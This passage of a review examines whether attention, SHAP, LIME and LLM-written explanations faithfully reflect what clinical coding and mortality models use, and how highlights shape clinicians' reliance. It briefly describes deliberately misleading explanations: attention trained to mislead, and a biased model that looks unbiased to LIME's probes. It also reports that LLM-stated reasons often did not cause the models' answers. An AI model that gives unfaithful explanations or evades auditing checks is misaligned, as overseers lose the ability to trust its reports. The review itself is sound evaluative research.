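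Next they shuffled the weights among the words of a note, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and the output often hardly changed. Finally, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the real ones while changing the output by no more than 0.01, and often found some that were almost completely different. They argued that if two conflicting heatmaps go with the same output, presenting either as the reason for it is misleading.

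Diabetes was an exception. When the model predicted the disease, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and it was hard to find very different weights that gave the same output. Jain and Wallace attribute this to a few words that almost always indicate diabetes. These positive predictions are the case closest to medical coding, in which a coder sees highlights only for codes the model has assigned. The modest τ of 0.38 does not contradict these results, because it is calculated over every word in notes that average 1,858 tokens, and the order of the unimportant words is mostly noise.

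Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the weights Jain and Wallace invented did not come from any model. A network computes its attention weights with parameters that it learns jointly with all its others, but Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false, and they proposed four tests of their own.

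In one test, the model had to weight all words equally. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia, but hardly changed for sorting news articles, so the news tasks were not useful for testing attention. Another test trained the same model from eight random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the attention weights varied a lot between these runs, so it is less surprising that Jain and Wallace found very different weights for those patients.

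In the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete "adversary", a model that imitates the original's outputs while keeping its attention as different as possible. One such model matched the original's F1 of 0.775 for diabetes with clearly different attention, although the attention differed less than Jain and Wallace's search for each text had suggested. The fourth test gave the attention weights to a simple network that processes each word without its context. If the weights identify important words, they should help this network too.

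| Weights given to the simple network | F1, diabetes | F1, anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| From an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The original weights were the most useful for diabetes, so they are not arbitrary. The adversary's poor result on diabetes is weaker evidence than it looks, because this adversary was pushed further from the original than the one that matched the original's performance, and its own F1 had already dropped to 0.690. For anaemia, the adversary's weights worked as well as the original ones. The test also shows that attention finds words that are useful for the task, but it does not show that the original model's output depended on them.

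Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their adversarial models should worry anyone looking for a single faithful explanation. Later work has mostly narrowed the claims. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the adversarial method failed to produce different attention for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another, so the problem depends on the task. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) advises extreme care in drawing conclusions from attention patterns.

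*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a language model that was told not to produce a certain word. The forbidden word in the instruction received nearly the same average attention weight when the model failed (0.011) as when it obeyed (0.012). The paper concludes that attention shows where information is routed but does not directly show how the model uses it.

Neither "Attention is not Explanation" nor "Attention is not not Explanation" is right as a general rule. A high attention weight is a reason to test whether the model used a word, and the test must be run on that same model. The LSTM results may not carry over to PLM-ICD, which is a much larger network.

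### Checking against a model whose reasons are known

Naylor, French and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff*, avoided having to determine what a neural network used by explaining a logistic regression instead. The model predicted death in hospital from the parts of MIMIC-III discharge summaries that cover what staff would know at admission. Each word's contribution to the prediction is its weight multiplied by its value in the note, so explanations can be compared with the true one.

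For one patient, a 77-year-old man on Coumadin who had fallen and arrived unresponsive, SHAP's list of the most important words matched the true list almost exactly. It differed by including "coumadin" and leaving out the token that stands for any number. LIME's list shared only "intubated" and the word stem "unrespons" with the true list.

This is stronger evidence against LIME on long notes than for SHAP. For a linear model, SHAP's score normally reduces to a word's weight times the difference between its value and the average value, so SHAP should come close. This does not show it would do as well on a BERT model. One patient is also very little evidence, although Naylor and colleagues report a similar pattern for a second readable model.

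They then scored explanations with two measures that need no known answer. Infidelity adds random noise to the numbers that represent the note and compares the change in output that the explanation predicts with the change that occurs:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

If an explanation implies that a disturbance should lower the output by 0.15 and the output falls by 0.25, the squared error is 0.01. A lower error means the explanation more closely matches the change in output.

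Local Lipschitz measures how much an explanation e changes when the note x changes slightly to x′, and takes the worst case:

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Naylor and colleagues made the slightly altered notes by giving each word a 10% chance of being swapped for one of the ten words closest to it in meaning. They used 15 altered versions of each of 35 notes. In the next table, BigBird is a BERT-like model that can process long texts, and saliency is a method that uses only the gradient.

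| Model | Explanation | Infidelity | Local Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | True | 0.0019 | 1.84 |
| Logistic regression | SHAP | 0.0018 | 0.41 |
| Logistic regression | LIME | 0.0019 | 1.08 |
| BigBird | Integrated gradients | 0.0344 | 21.5 |
| BigBird | Saliency | 0.0643 | 32.8 |

The true explanation does not score best on either measure. On infidelity, it scores almost the same as LIME, which missed most of the true words in the published example. Naylor and colleagues call this counterintuitive and want better ways to apply the measure to text. On local Lipschitz, the true explanation scores worst of the three for logistic regression. This makes sense because explanations score better when they change less, and a method that highlighted the same words in every note would get a perfect score of zero.

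They also conclude that logistic regression offers substantially better explanations than BigBird, although its AUROC is lower (0.81 against 0.84). Its explanations are better in one sense, because anyone can read the model's weights. The two numerical measures are weaker evidence, because the models represent text on different scales.

### A simple model that imitates the complex one

If a simple model can reproduce a complex model's outputs, the simple model's weights might serve as an explanation. Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2022), in *Model Distillation for Faithful Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, trained linear "students" on word counts from MIMIC-III discharge summaries. Each student learned to predict the probability that a "teacher" network gave to one code, and never saw the codes the hospital had assigned. Training takes minutes on an ordinary processor and works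 even if only the teacher's outputs are available. The 2021 version, *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, points out that the method, unlike LIME, also needs no artificially altered notes.

The table shows how well the student models reproduced the decisions of three teacher models. For comparison, it includes an ordinary logistic regression trained on the hospital's codes without using any teacher's output.

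| Teacher | AUROC, student | AUROC, ordinary model | F1, student | F1, ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR-CAML | 0.995 | 0.936 | 0.416 | 0.353 |
| HAN | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.454 | 0.511 |
| TransICD | 0.960 | 0.927 | 0.592 | 0.580 |

Wood-Doughty and colleagues call the students quite faithful, but only the AUROC supports that. A high AUROC is easy to get when there are thousands of possible codes and most don't apply to a given patient. The ordinary model reached 0.994 for HAN without being trained to imitate it. On F1, which measures how closely the student's assigned codes match the teacher's, the students did little better than the ordinary model, or worse. Some of the shortfall may come from the fixed cut-off of 0.5.

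A student model could reproduce the teacher's outputs perfectly and still rely on different words in the notes. For example, atrial fibrillation and warfarin often occur together, so if the teacher relies on mentions of the diagnosis, the student could learn to match its predictions by relying on mentions of the drug. Wood-Doughty and colleagues suggest checking that the student and teacher agree on a prediction before using one to explain the other. This check catches cases where their predictions differ, but not cases where they reach the same prediction from different words.

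DR-CAML's attention and its student sometimes select the same text. For a foreign body in the airway, both picked a passage about a bronchoscopy that found a large mucus plug. For a depression code, however, DR-CAML picked a passage listing an overdose, a suicide attempt and depression, while the student picked a remark that psychiatry had evaluated the patient. The students' earlier lead in plausibility mostly disappears in the published version, where the classifier that imitates a physician accepts 52 of the student's 99 snippets and 48 of DR-CAML's, with almost identical uncertainty ranges. The judgements of Kim and colleagues' professional coders, who rejected most snippets from a similar method, are better evidence about plausibility.

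### Words that matter to the model and not to the reader

Ravichandran, Grune and colleagues (2024) ran both kinds of test on the same task in *XAI for Better Exploitation of Text in Medical Decision Support*. They predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care in MIMIC-III, combining notes processed by Huang and colleagues' ClinicalBERT with measurements such as blood pressure. To test faithfulness, they masked the highest-scoring tokens and recorded how far the AUROC fell from 0.80, its starting value for text alone.

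| Tokens masked | Highest-scoring | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.769 | 0.801 |
| 10 | 0.744 | 0.800 |
| 15 | 0.734 | 0.799 |

Masking random tokens did not change the model's accuracy, so the masking itself was harmless and the model did use the selected tokens. The test is fairly coarse because it measures accuracy over all patients rather than the change in each patient's output.

A final-year medical student then marked the relevant text for 200 patients. This text overlapped little with the model's highlights, with an F1 between 0.075 and 0.166 even under lenient matching. Part of the mismatch arose because the student marked each condition once, while the model highlighted repeated mentions. Two other differences are more serious. The model highlighted only "melena" where the student marked "no melena" (no black, bloody stools), and it tended to pick out long-standing illnesses, while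 the student focused more on acute ones.

There was only one annotator, so we don't know how much two clinicians would have differed. Together, the two results are still a useful real example of highlights that affect a model's predictions but that a medically trained reader would mostly not have chosen.

Removing height and weight from the model that used only measurements lowered its AUROC from 0.80 to 0.78, although the team's medical expert considered both irrelevant to survival. The two values were often missing and filled in with defaults. Perhaps the model learned from whether staff recorded them, or from weight as a sign of fluid balance.

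### When methods disagree

In *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) compared five methods on the same predictions: SHAP, LIME, occlusion, input-times-gradient and attention-times-gradient. The model sorted abstracts of medical articles into five disease categories, with no training for that task. The researchers took the top 20 tokens from each method and measured the overlap between the lists by intersection over union.

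The methods agreed closely on well-defined categories but less on the vague one, general pathological conditions, where the model also made the most mistakes. A reviewer could therefore treat disagreement between methods as a sign that a prediction is doubtful, but couldn't tell from it which method is right. There may be no single best method, since SHAP and integrated gradients did about equally well in Zhou and colleagues' masking test despite scoring tokens differently. Methods can also agree and still be wrong, because occlusion, LIME and SHAP all rely on altered text and so can share the same errors.

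Testing highlights with small changes in wording raises the same difficulty. If "warfarin" becomes "Coumadin" and the highlight moves to another line, the highlighting method may be unstable, or the model may treat the two names differently. BigBird's high local Lipschitz values are consistent with either possibility. A researcher can distinguish them only by checking how the model's output depends on the words in each version, which requires the same removal tests, with the same problems.

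### The case against training for plausibility

Suppose a company tries ten highlighting methods and keeps the one that coders like best. For the warfarin model, it will keep a method that highlights "atrial fibrillation", and the coders will not learn about the shortcut. Coders' approval becomes weaker evidence of what the model used as more effort goes into winning it. Training can have the same effect as selection. Edin and colleagues suspected this when training on marked evidence improved PLM-ICD's attention highlights but hardly improved its gradient highlights.

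Explanations can also be made misleading on purpose. DeYoung and colleagues cite research in which models learned to produce misleading attention weights. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* describes an attack on LIME, which queries a model with altered inputs. A biased model can produce unbiased outputs for those inputs and still make biased decisions on real ones.

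Training for plausibility is arguably safe if the explanation is part of the model. In a system like InfoCal, one component selects words and a second sees only those words. DeYoung and colleagues regard such systems as inherently faithful because we know which text the second component received. Training the selector on human-marked evidence therefore changes what the prediction is based on. In their tests, this training often improved agreement with people but had no consistent effect on accuracy. On a fact-checking dataset, one such system scored 0.81 (token F1) for its evidence and 0.88 for its verdicts.

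This works for the second component but not for the first, the selector, which still reads the whole note. The selector could base the code on "warfarin" but pass on "atrial fibrillation" because people prefer that highlight. In a note that says "no atrial fibrillation", it might drop the "no". The system therefore still needs testing, for instance by removing "warfarin" from the full note and checking whether the selection changes.

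Wood-Doughty and colleagues suggest a different compromise, choosing a form of explanation that people can read and then optimising only for faithfulness. This order seems right. Clinicians' preferences are a good guide to the length and layout of a highlight, and their markings can help to train a better model. But neither their preferences nor their markings should decide which highlighting method accurately shows what an existing model used.

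### Explanations that language models write

Removal tests also work on the explanations that large language models give in words. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, from September 2026, tested six models on 150 questions from a collection in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each question described a patient and offered five answers. The models were asked to reason step by step, list the key clinical concepts and choose an answer. The researchers then removed each listed concept from the question and asked again. If the answer changed, they counted the concept as a real cause of the original answer.

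One question described a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini answered that the baby would have low levels of parathyroid hormone and listed five concepts. Its answer stayed the same when the researchers removed the facial features or the mother's substance use, but changed when they removed the heart defect. Three of the five concepts counted as causes. Two of these, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, appear to be the model's conclusions rather than findings in the question, so it is unclear what the researchers removed to test them.

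Across all models and questions, only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer. The share was lower when the original answer was correct (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%). It was also lower for questions that a model answered more consistently over ten repeated runs (correlation −0.47). The researchers infer that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and add the reasons afterwards.

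There is a less alarming possible explanation for the figures. A well-written exam question contains several clues to the right answer, so removing one often leaves enough to answer it. A concept can therefore be a real reason for the model's answer and still fail the test, as "atrial fibrillation" does for the model that accepts either the diagnosis or the drug. Correct answers would be especially likely to have several clues supporting them. The researchers acknowledge that redundant clues can distort the score and suggest removing several concepts at once.

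A second problem is that some answers may have changed by chance. OpenBioLLM, the least accurate of the six models, gave its most common answer in only 73% of repeated runs, and removing a concept changed its answer 28% of the time. If the removal test used the same settings, repeating the unchanged question could have produced about as many changes, but the study reports no such control. Random changes would also explain much of why the reasons given for inconsistent and wrong answers seemed more faithful. Chance explains fewer of the changes for MedGemma, a medical model from Google, which was 96% consistent and changed its answer 23% of the time when a concept was removed.

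The models agreed with each other on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of the cited concepts. Much of this difference may be in wording rather than in the models' reasons, because one model's own lists from repeated runs overlapped by just 3% to 14%.

The study tested the answers more directly by rewording the questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote three paraphrases of each question, meant to keep every clinical detail. MedGemma gave its original answer to 90% of them and OpenBioLLM to 49%. Some paraphrases may have lost a detail, and chance again accounts for some of the changed answers. All six models are also well behind the best models of late 2026, and exam questions are much tidier than hospital notes. The study gives good reason to check a written explanation before relying on it, but its 23.3% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often such explanations are true.

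## How highlights change clinicians' decisions

A coder who sees the suggested ICD-9 code 427.31 next to a highlighted "atrial fibrillation" must still accept or reject the code. The highlight is useful if it helps her accept right codes and reject wrong ones, which *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) calls appropriate reliance. Overreliance is following a model when it is wrong, and underreliance is overriding it when it is right. Average accuracy counts both kinds of error together, so it can improve while overreliance gets worse, if underreliance falls by more.

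| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right codes accepted, out of 80 | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong codes rejected, out of 20 | 15 | 8 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 79 | 84 |

The highlights raise her accuracy by five points, but she accepts 12 wrong codes instead of five. Her accuracy improves only because right suggestions are four times as common as wrong ones. A hospital that worries more about false diagnoses than missed ones might prefer her work without the highlights.

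### What clinicians say they want

Many studies ask clinicians which explanations they like but don't measure their decisions. *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (Hou and Wang, 2025) surveyed 32 American clinicians about a BERT-type model that predicts death in hospital from MIMIC-III admission notes. Twenty-five were nurses and three were physicians. Each saw LIME highlights, attention highlights, three similar past patients, and a GPT-4-written list of reasons for and against the prediction.

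Fifteen participants ranked GPT-4's written reasons first, and 12 chose LIME. Participants found GPT-4's reasons concise, easy to follow and close to their own thinking, and some thought such text could help them explain a prognosis to patients. Fourteen liked that LIME highlighted words such as "intubated" and "unresponsive". Nobody ranked attention first, and 21 complained that its highlights had little to do with the outcome. Several were especially bothered to see "of" and "with" highlighted.

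However, a different model made the predictions. GPT-4 received the note and the predicted outcome, and wrote arguments for and against that outcome without any information about how the other model had reached it. The clinicians therefore preferred a well-written argument that might have nothing to do with the prediction model's reasoning. Hou and Wang also checked the examples beforehand for obviously incorrect or irrelevant content, so the survey could not show whether clinicians would notice a bad explanation.

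Showing clinicians similar patients built more trust than either kind of highlight. Hou and Wang explain that clinicians also rely on past cases when they make decisions. Yet participants preferred this method least for real clinical use, and 14 criticised the quality of the explanations. Some of them wanted closer matches. The trust also had a weak basis, because the software retrieved only patients whose outcome matched the prediction. If the model predicted death, clinicians saw three similar patients who had died and none who had survived. With 3,534 deaths to choose from, the software could probably make almost any prediction of death look well supported.

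*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compared three types of explanation in a study of 39 nurses and physicians. The model uses vital signs, laboratory results and other measurements to predict whether a ward patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Attribution explanations scored each measurement with integrated gradients. Counterfactual explanations showed which changes in the measurements would lower the predicted risk, and rule-based explanations listed conditions sufficient for the prediction.

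Participants rated whether each explanation increased their trust in the prediction, on a scale from −2 to +2. Attribution averaged 0.54, counterfactuals 0.37 and rules 0.30. Attribution also scored highest for understanding and led participants to make the most changes to their own lists of the five most important measurements. Thirty of the 39 participants preferred a short list of top factors to a complete one, and 18 wanted to see several types of explanation together.

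These results favour short attribution displays, at least for tables of measurements. But in all five cases the model flagged a patient whom an expert also considered high risk, so greater trust was appropriate. The study therefore cannot show whether attribution would have increased trust in a false alarm just as much. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can lead to worse decisions when the prediction is wrong.

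In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed fourteen Australian intensive care doctors and nurses. The researchers presented two cases in which an alert about a deteriorating patient was correct but two explanation methods gave different reasons or ranked them differently. The clinicians mostly tolerated this because they would review the patient anyway. They cared more about accurate alerts than accurate explanations, and thought explanations would matter most to junior staff and while a tool was still new.

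That attitude makes sense at the bedside, where an examination provides independent evidence. A coder usually has only the record, which the model has also read. Giving explanations mainly to junior staff also poses a problem, since *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* reports that novices tend to overrely on AI because they are worse at detecting its errors.

### Heatmaps from deliberately biased models

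Regulators have called for explanations partly because they hope clinicians will use them to catch a model's mistakes. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a randomized experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

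Without AI, the participants were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw predictions from an accurate model for three patients and from a deliberately biased model for three others. About half of them also saw heatmaps showing which areas of the X-ray the model had used. The table shows the change in accuracy from this baseline, in percentage points.

| | Accurate model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
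| Prediction only | +2.9 | −11.3 |
| Prediction and heatmap | +4.4 | −9.1 |

The biased model harmed clinicians' decisions much more than the accurate model helped them, and the heatmaps made little difference in either case. With the biased model, the estimated benefit of the heatmaps was 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they might have prevented more than half of the harm or added slightly to it. The experiment gives no good reason to rely on heatmaps as a safeguard, though it does not prove that they were useless.

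University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which gave patients aged 80 or older a high probability of pneumonia. The model's heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Clinicians could therefore see signs of the shortcut, but their accuracy did not recover. Jabbour said clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it conveys.

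The equivalent in a note would be the warfarin model highlighting "fall" as a reason for predicting atrial fibrillation. A coder might question that word more readily than a doctor would question a coloured patch of bone, because its meaning is immediately clear. But many shortcuts in notes are ordinary clinical words, such as "pale" in the nursing notes that revealed patients' race. The X-ray result is a reason for caution about highlighted text, though the effect may differ in size.

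Other experiments also found that most of the benefit came from the AI's advice and little from the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when a heatmap was added to the prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons saw the heatmap only after the prediction, so they had fewer errors left to correct.

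*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a much larger benefit. Its 121 participants identified 60% to 62% of patients with strep throat when they received AI advice with supporting information, compared with 10% when they used a clinical scoring rule. One group saw information about the AI's performance, another saw each feature's contribution, and the third saw similar examples. All three groups did about equally well, so the experiment is good evidence that the advice helped, but it does not show that feature contributions helped more than performance information.

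### Highlighted passages beside an answer

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested advice accompanied by highlighted text. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin diseases. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system that combines a language model with a search of medical guidelines and a textbook. Up to five passages that CORA had cited appeared below the answer, with the relevant sentences highlighted. The physicians judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

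| | Right after seeing CORA | Wrong after seeing CORA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 498 | 23 | 521 |
| Wrong at first | 110 | 105 | 215 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and 37 of the 46 physicians improved. This is a substantial benefit, although some of it may have come from a second chance to think about the question. The average does not show that 23 answers changed from right to wrong.

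Chanda and colleagues measured reliance only on decisions in which the physician or CORA, but not both, was right. They also separated cases in which the physician thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer from cases in which the physician thought none did.

| | Physician switched to CORA's right answer | Physician kept a right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one passage seemed to support CORA | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
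| No passage seemed to support CORA | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| All | 110 of 171 (64%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |

When CORA was wrong, physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a passage seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where none did. They accepted both good and bad advice more often when a passage seemed to support it.

Physicians more often relied on CORA too little than too much. They rejected its right answer 61 times, and gave up a right answer of their own for its wrong one 17 times. CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so physicians who copied every answer would have done better than 82.6%. Encouraging physicians to rely on the system more would have improved the average on this test, but could do harm with a less accurate system.

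The study cannot show that the highlights caused either effect, because every physician saw both passages and highlights and no group saw the answer alone. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already inclined to agree with it may have been more willing to see support in the text. The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues therefore call for experiments that vary the correctness of the answer and the quality of the evidence separately.

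The passages came from reference works rather than hospital notes, and the questions came from exams. The software chose sentences relevant to the question or to any of the possible answers, without access to CORA's selected answer. A highlight for code 427.31, by contrast, marks only what supports that code, so it could well be more persuasive. Chanda and colleagues also cite an imaging study in which heatmaps made radiologists defer faster to both correct and incorrect diagnoses.

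### Do highlights save time?

Clinicians expect highlights to save time. In Hou and Wang's survey, nine of the 12 participants who ranked LIME first thought it would save considerable or significant time, and one remarked, "Highlight saves time and we need that." Results from timed studies are less clear.

In *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026), ten certified coders at a Taiwanese hospital processed 10,688 discharge summaries over 13 weeks. They rotated between coding by hand and working with one of three AI models. One model, a hierarchical attention network (HAN), highlighted key terms for the codes it predicted. Coders were faster with every model than by hand, but HAN saved the least time and received less favourable ratings than BioMistral, the most accurate of the three.

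This comparison is weak evidence about highlights, because HAN was also by far the worst at coding. Its F1 on the trial's summaries was 0.22, compared with 0.53 for PubMedGPT-2 and at least 0.75 for BioMistral. Coders using HAN had to correct more codes, and good highlights could hardly have made up for that. A useful trial would give coders the same model with and without highlights.

Speed is also an incomplete measure of success. PubMedGPT-2 saved more time than BioMistral, although it was less accurate. Dai and colleagues say coding accuracy held up. However, they do not compare the coders' accuracy across the four ways of working, so some of the time saved could have come from less checking. The weekly rotation may have mixed the models' effects with changes in workload, and a national switch to a new ICD version ended the trial early.

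Code suggestions can save time without any highlights. In *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025), 15 participants each coded 20 Swedish discharge summaries, half of them with a tool that suggested five to seven codes. The tool reduced median coding time by a reported 46% on long notes but made no significant difference on short ones. Accuracy rose from 62% to 67% on long notes and from 60% to 70% on short ones, but both increases could be due to chance.

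The time saving is probably overstated. Five of the six people who used the tool on the long notes were Swedish and so were reading their own language, while six of the nine who coded those notes by hand were Norwegian. The mostly Swedish group was also slightly faster on the short notes, which it coded without the tool. Chomutare and colleagues describe an earlier Taiwanese trial, led by Chen, with the opposite pattern. Its tool hardly reduced coding time, but the coders' median F1 rose from 0.83 to 0.92.

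*MKE-Coder* (2025) comes closer to testing evidence and suggestions together. For each code it recommends, the system shows coders supporting passages from Chinese medical records. Two coders with two to five years' experience worked through 100 records, and their accuracy was about 3.3% higher with the system than when they worked alone or used another automatic coding method. This is encouraging, but two coders are too few to show how much others would gain.

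The evidence from clinicians at work is just as limited. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested risk curves and feature importance scores with kidney specialists and obstetricians. Junior clinicians were about 32% faster with the tool, but that analysis included only three of them. Accuracy improved by 10% among eight clinicians with usable data, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.619).

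### Missing what the highlight leaves out

Highlights save coders time partly by letting them read less of the note. *MKE-Coder* defines "fully supported" evidence as evidence that lets coders trust a code and skip the rest of the record. This works well if the evidence is complete. But a highlight might mark "atrial fibrillation" in the admission history when a cardiologist has written two pages later, "Monitoring normal, atrial fibrillation excluded." A coder who reads only the highlighted words would then accept a diagnosis that the hospital has ruled out.

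Negation can cause the same mistake within a single phrase. For example, Ravichandran and colleagues' mortality model highlighted "melena" but not the "no" before it. Most coders would notice the "no" if they read the whole line, so showing some context around each highlight should prevent many such errors, though it does not help when the contrary finding is on another page.

In Levy and colleagues' annotation experiment, clinicians marked fewer passages of their own when software had already marked some, which suggests that this risk is real. Its size is unknown because none of the trials described here placed a contradiction outside the highlighted text and counted how many readers found it.

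Software can also mark text that readers might otherwise miss. *CARE* (2026) tested a system that compares an AI-written summary with the original medical text and flags important sentences the summary left out. Three clinicians reviewed summaries with and without the flags. With the flags, coverage of the omitted content rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, and all three clinicians highlighted more true omissions themselves.

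The gain may be smaller in practice. The clinicians themselves highlighted only 52.2% of the flagged sentences, and nobody scored the final edited summaries, so the coverage figure does not show how much of the missing content ended up in them. All three clinicians also co-authored the study. Still, the result suggests that the effect of highlighting depends on what the software highlights. A coding system could likewise highlight evidence against a code in a second colour, as the LIME display in Hou and Wang's survey used different colours for words that pointed to death and to survival.

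Another option is to make the reader do more of the checking. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing systems that require an explicit check before a physician changes an answer. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* reports that designs that force people to think can reduce overreliance but make a tool less pleasant to use. In medical coding, an extra check would also take some of the time the highlights were supposed to save.

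## Using highlights to justify a classification

A coder who cites the words "atrial fibrillation" to justify code 427.31 usually means that the note documents the diagnosis. A company that highlights the same words may want her to believe that its model relied on them to assign the code. Her manager may take them as a sign that the code is correct. These three claims need different tests.

| Claim | Test for a diagnosis code | Test for a predicted death |
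|---|---|---|
| Evidence: the note supports the label | A qualified coder reads the passage in context and applies the coding rules | A clinician judges whether the passage describes a real risk |
| Reliance: the model used the passage | Rerun the model without the passage, then with the passage alone | The same |
| Correctness: the label is right | Experts code the whole record without seeing the model's answer | Compare predicted risks with what happened to many patients |

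None of these claims guarantees another. The hypothetical warfarin model gives the invented patient the right code, and the note contains good evidence for it, but the model does not rely on that evidence. A different model might rely heavily on "atrial fibrillation" in the sentence "No sign of atrial fibrillation" and wrongly assign the code.

One patient's outcome cannot show whether a predicted risk of death was correct. A model that predicts a 30% risk is not necessarily wrong if the patient survives. Researchers therefore check calibration across many patients. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 30%, about 30 should die. If 50 die, the model underestimates the risk, even if its highlights look sensible.

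An auditor checking a bill needs evidence and correctness but can ignore reliance. The passage can come from a separate language model, as long as it is in the note and supports the code. A hospital that wants to file codes without human review has more reason to care about reliance, because the warfarin model may do well for years and then fail as doctors switch to newer drugs.

### Four kinds of highlight

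The next table combines plausibility with faithfulness. All the examples are invented.

| Highlight | Coding example | Mortality example | What a reviewer may conclude and do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible and faithful | "Atrial fibrillation" is highlighted, and the code disappears without it | "Metastatic cancer" is highlighted, and the risk falls from 60% to 25% without it | The model used a sensible passage, but the label may still be wrong. Read the context and look for contrary findings. |
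| Plausible but unfaithful | "Atrial fibrillation" is highlighted, but the model used "warfarin" and "fall" | "Intubated" is highlighted, but the model used "family meeting held" | The passage may support the label but does not explain the output. Decide from the record and report the mismatch. |
| Faithful but implausible | "Warfarin" and "fall" are highlighted, and the model used them | "Weight not recorded" is highlighted, and the model used it | The model may have a shortcut, or may have found a sign the reviewer overlooked. Decide from the record and ask the developers to test similar patients. |
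| Neither | A full stop is highlighted, but the model used "atrial fibrillation" | "With" is highlighted, but the model used "metastatic cancer" | The highlighting failed, which is no evidence against the label. Ignore it and decide from the record. |

A reviewer can see whether a highlight is plausible, but faithful and unfaithful highlights look the same on the screen. Software could offer a button that reruns the model without the highlighted words and then with those words alone. With the warfarin model, the coder would learn that the code probably depended on something other than the highlighted words. Gaps in the text can also affect the model's output, so she should treat the result as a reason to look further.

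A faithful but implausible explanation can be medically important. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a readable model of death from pneumonia that learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care and the extra treatment saved lives. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. A doctor would have been right to object to "asthma" as a reason for low risk, even though the model did use it to predict lower risk.

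### A wrong label with a convincing, unfaithful highlight

Suppose a referral letter copied into a note lists atrial fibrillation. Four pages later, a cardiologist writes that the old heart tracing showed only harmless extra beats and that the patient takes warfarin for a leg clot. The warfarin model assigns 427.31, the code for atrial fibrillation, and the display highlights the diagnosis in the letter. A coder who checks the highlighted line sees the disease named there and accepts the wrong code.

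The letter could have caused an error in the diagnosis model too, but then the highlight would have been faithful. The developers would know which phrase caused the error and could add training notes in which a later entry overturns an earlier diagnosis. Adding these notes would probably do little for the warfarin model, which would assign the code even without the letter. The coder's approval also puts the wrong code in the hospital's records, and if the hospital later retrains the model on those records, the code will reinforce the shortcut.

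The problem could be worse with mortality prediction. A team that sees a high predicted risk next to the highlighted word "intubated" might become more willing to limit treatment. If the patient then died, the prediction would appear correct in the hospital's statistics.

A reviewer has few warning signs in such cases. Beckh and colleagues examined 50 trained versions of PLM-ICD and found that the models missed codes more often when they highlighted fewer words. The test left out wrongly suggested codes, so it does not show whether short highlights would help coders spot them. Chanda and colleagues' experiment suggests that a convincing passage does the most harm here, since physicians mostly gave up their own correct answers when a passage seemed to support the system's wrong one.

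### The argument for validation instead

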